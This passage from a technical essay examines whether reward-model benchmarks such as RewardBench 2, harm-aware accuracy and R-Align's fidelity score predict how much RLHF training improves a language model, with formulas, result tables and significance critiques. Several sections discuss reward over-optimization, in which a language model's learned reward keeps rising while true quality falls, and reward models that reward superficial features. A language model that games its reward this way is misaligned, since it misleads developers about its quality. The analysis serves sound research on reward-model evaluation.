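A better distance of the same kind couldn't measure learning speed either. Shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the worst-case regret between a reward and its shaped version is zero. STARC's lower bound then requires the distance between them to be zero too, even if agents learn faster from one than from the other. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which scores rewards by how they rank recorded trajectories, states that it aims to produce rewards that match the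 intended goal, not rewards that can train policies.

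## Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained language model?

The distances in the previous section compare a learned reward with the task reward, which developers of language models rarely have. They usually have only judgements that one output is better than another, so they check a reward model by its ranking accuracy. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for output y to prompt x, and let each of n test examples contain one good output y⁺ and K worse ones. Then

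$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,r(x_i,y_i^{+})>\max_{k\le K}\,r(x_i,y_{i,k}^{-})\Big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the good output scores highest and 0 otherwise. Random scoring gives 50% with one worse output per example and 25% with three.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters on its benchmark takes only about eight minutes. To test whether benchmark scores predict how much a trained language model improves, researchers train separate copies of one language model with different reward models, then correlate the copies' improvements with their reward models' scores. Each reward model provides only one data point, however many prompts the benchmark contains, and each data point requires at least one training run.

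### Picking outputs and training on them

A reward model can improve a language model's outputs in two ways. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model generates N outputs for a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy and changes with every update.

Best-of-N limits the damage that a scoring error can do. If the language model writes a bad output with probability p, that output appears among N samples with probability at most Np. An output that turns up once in 10,000 tries can therefore make up at most 0.16% of best-of-16 results, however much the reward model overrates it. Training has no such limit and can lead the language model to write that same output most of the time.

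Researchers call it *over-optimization* when the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized outputs against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. Its change fitted two simple curves,

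$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. So the same reward model can look helpful or harmful depending on how hard one optimizes.

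Two papers from 2024 questioned whether ranking accuracy predicts the performance of the trained language model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al.) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen et al.) reported that moderately accurate reward models could produce better language models than highly accurate ones.

Best-of-N results don't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in PPO training either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several reward models on 500 held-out prompts, using another reward model as the gold standard. Three of them did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but during PPO training the gold score soon fell with two of them.

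### High benchmark scores and little improvement

Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so they can't have come from the tests later used to evaluate the language model. Each example has one correct output and three wrong ones, except for the questions with several right answers.

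In the best-of-N experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 outputs for each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its picks on the seven tests. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak language model because when they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 outputs were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 therefore applies when enough of the outputs are wrong for the choice of reward model to matter.

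They then trained the same language model with PPO on 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. Before training, the average was 54.1. (The two results columns below average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 decent ones from the Tulu line | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
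| 3 poor ones from the Tulu line | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the Tulu line, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Of all 17 reward models, the three in the last row have the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but training with them barely improved the language model. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.9, raised the language model's score from 54.1 to 54.5, while one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it to 60.2. Among the nine decent Tulu reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to how well the language model did after training.

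Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.92 between benchmark score and best-of-16 result, and 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. The PPO correlation depends on a single reward model, the one that scored 6.1. Malik and colleagues had deliberately made bad reward models by flipping the preference labels. Without that model, the best-of-16 correlation is still 0.87, but the PPO correlation drops to 0.21. So the benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it is little help in choosing which of the others to train on. Four other benchmarks showed the same pattern on these 17 models.

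Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to lineage. The language model and the Llama-based reward models share a base model, but different organizations trained them further in different ways. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for the explanation. Only three reward models came from the other line, and the only language model trained was a Tulu model. Training a Llama language model on the same rewards would show whether the mismatch caused the poor results or whether these three reward models are just bad to learn from.

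### Ranking errors that do little harm

A benchmark could also fail to predict the trained language model because it counts ranking errors that may matter little in training. Policy gradient methods make an output more likely if it scores above the language model's current average, and generally less likely if it scores below. Suppose the reward model gives the better of two outputs 0.2 and the worse one 0.4, while the language model's outputs average 0.5. The benchmark would count this ranking as an error, but training will tend to make both outputs less likely.

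Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, therefore proposed a *harm-aware accuracy* that forgives such errors:

$$\text{HAcc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{k\le K}\,r(x_i,y_{i,k}^{-})<\max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^{+}),\,\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big].$$

V̄(x) is the average reward-model score of ten outputs that the language model writes to prompt x before training. The example above counts as an error under plain accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because 0.4 is below 0.5. Some errors may even help, by steering the language model away from mediocre outputs. Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than plain accuracy, and unlike plain accuracy it can differ between language models. Giving more weight to outputs that the language model is likely to write didn't help consistently.

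To test the measure, they trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, three times each. A further reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the correct rankings and measured the improvement. They asked how well each accuracy correlates with improvement, and how much a developer would lose by simply choosing the most accurate reward model. The second quantity is the *selection regret*:

$$100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

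where R_best is the largest improvement that any of the 13 produced and R_chosen is the improvement under the chosen one. The table gives values calculated from the rounded results for each reward model:

| Language model | Rank correlation, plain | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Regret, plain | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
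| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts better, but that its correlation with improvement stays below 0.4 and can be negative. Even this advantage is uncertain, because with 13 reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero. The two regrets of 0% both come from the same reward model narrowly overtaking the same other model.

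One of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B, shows why no single score can work for every language model. Its plain accuracy is 83%, the sixth highest. Of all the reward models, it improved OLMo the most and the larger Llama the least. Qwen and the smaller Llama ended up far worse than before training, and a GPT judge preferred the trained small Llama to the untrained one in only 0.9% of comparisons. Plain accuracy can't predict these differences because it is the same for all four language models. Harm-aware accuracy does vary between them, but it didn't predict the two failures either, at 85% for the small Llama and 83% for Qwen.

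These results also count against a general rule that a language model improves most with a reward model from its own lineage. Qwen improved most with a reward model built on Llama, gaining 2.26 points on ArmoRM's scale. With the four reward models built on Qwen, it gained between 2.20 and 2.21 points.

The choice of test prompts also mattered. Shang and colleagues measured the accuracies above on prompts from the language models' own training set. When they used the RewardBench 2 prompts, accuracy correlated negatively with improvement. Choosing the reward model most accurate on those prompts would have lost 28% of the possible improvement for the larger Llama, 24% for the smaller one, 25% for OLMo and 6% for Qwen.

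### Correlations from six or seven reward models

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so the reasoning can be checked too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model picks the better of two replies, which is sympathetic, but only because it has bullet points. Plain accuracy counts this as a success, but a language model trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points.

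Lai and colleagues therefore count a verdict only if the stated reasons also match a reference. If a reward model has accuracy Acc and a share s of its correct verdicts rest on the wrong reasons, its *fidelity score* is

$$F=\text{Acc}\times(1-s).$$

Two of their reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, have nearly the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%) on HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons. But s is 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B, so their fidelity scores are 30.6% and 44.5%. When the researchers trained the same language model on each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but results on independent tests collapsed with RRM-32B and kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

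Across all of Lai and colleagues' reward models, the trained language model's average test result had a correlation of 0.366 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with the fidelity score, which checks the reward model's reasons. Most of that gap comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The paper doesn't state how many reward models the figures cover, but the published results fit a total of seven. Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven to give matching reasons, and those two produced the best language models. Their training method may therefore work well even if the fidelity score predicts less reliably than 0.947 suggests.

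The fidelity score also depends on another language model, Gemini-3-Pro. It prepared the reference reasons (for HelpSteer3, it based them on human comments) and judged whether each rationale matched them. In a check on 53 cases, its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each test pair contains two outputs of good general quality, but only one meets the user's criteria. To validate the benchmark, they used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, with a small Qwen language model. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. For two older personalized benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or lower.

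With six reward models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.89 to be significant. The difference between 0.26 and 0.37 comes from two neighbours in the ranking swapping places. InternLM2-1.8B is the least accurate of the six, with accuracy below 50% in one of the three subject areas, yet the language models trained with it ranked second in both tests.

Ma, Gao and colleagues emphasize another measure, NDCG, which mainly rewards a benchmark for ranking the best models correctly. It came to 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO. But with their formula and six models, any order that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are reversed. A random order therefore has at least a one-in-six chance of scoring that high.

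They also report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 1,000 comparisons in each subject area, and conclude that the rankings are robust. These intervals support the benchmark scores but don't make the correlation more certain. Similarly, in McKinney and colleagues' retraining tests, training more agents on the same ten rewards couldn't make up for having so few rewards.

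| Test | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with results | Needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 (0.21 without the worst) | 0.48 |
| Shang and colleagues, four language models | 13 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Lai and colleagues, PPO | 7 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Ma, Gao and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

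The thresholds are correct only if the reward models are independent. Many share a base model or training data, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

### A reward model in place of the task reward

Shang and colleagues measured improvement using ArmoRM as the task reward, but ArmoRM is also a learned reward and has errors. They repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and report that harm-aware accuracy again predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did.

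Their tables show a much larger change that they don't discuss. Both experiments included the same five other reward models from the new judge's family, Skywork V2. These five ranked fifth to ninth out of 13 when ArmoRM was the judge, but took the top five places when the judge came from their own family. The rank correlation with improvement rose from −0.1 to about 0.76 for plain accuracy, and from 0.4 to about 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy.

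This is probably partly because reward models with training similar to the judge's tend both to agree with it on the test examples and to push the language model towards outputs it rates highly. Among the eight reward models from outside the judge's family, the correlation for plain accuracy is only about 0.5, though that is still well above −0.1. Both the pessimistic and the optimistic figures partly measure how closely the reward models resemble the judge, so neither can be taken at face value.

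Tests with checkable answers avoid some of this problem. Malik and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both measure the trained language model partly on mathematics and programming problems. But these tests can't measure tact or good writing, the qualities for which developers most need a reward model. Ma, Gao and colleagues use a language model as the judge but give it the user's criteria. On the benchmark's own pairs, the judge's preferences matched those of human raters 97.5% of the time. Those pairs were designed to differ sharply on the user's criteria, so agreement may be lower on the outputs of trained language models, which are more similar.

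### One checkpoint instead of a learning curve

All of these correlations also depend on when the researchers measured the language model. Every copy of the language model starts out identical, so the effects of different reward models appear only during training. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, the gap between the two language models grew during training, and an earlier measurement would have made the two reward models look more alike.

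Malik and colleagues tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, much as *Eureka* does for robot policies. This suits a developer who can test every checkpoint and stop in time, but it hides over-optimization. Shang and colleagues stopped training after two passes through about 10,000 prompts. A reward model that agents learn from slowly will look worse at that point than it would after longer training, and one with a loophole may look better.

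Ranking accuracy does not measure how quickly a language model learns from a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) showed that learning can be slow even when the reward model orders every pair correctly, if its reward variance is low, meaning that the language model's typical outputs get nearly the same score. Shang and colleagues rescale the scores in each training batch to a standard spread, which makes the comparison between reward models fairer but removes some of the differences in learning speed that a developer would see without rescaling.

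None of these studies correlates benchmark scores with the area under the training curve, which would capture both slow learning and late collapse. Malik and colleagues' nine decent reward models would be a good first test. The best checkpoints of the language models trained with them score within 1.2 points of each other, but some may have reached that level much sooner than others.
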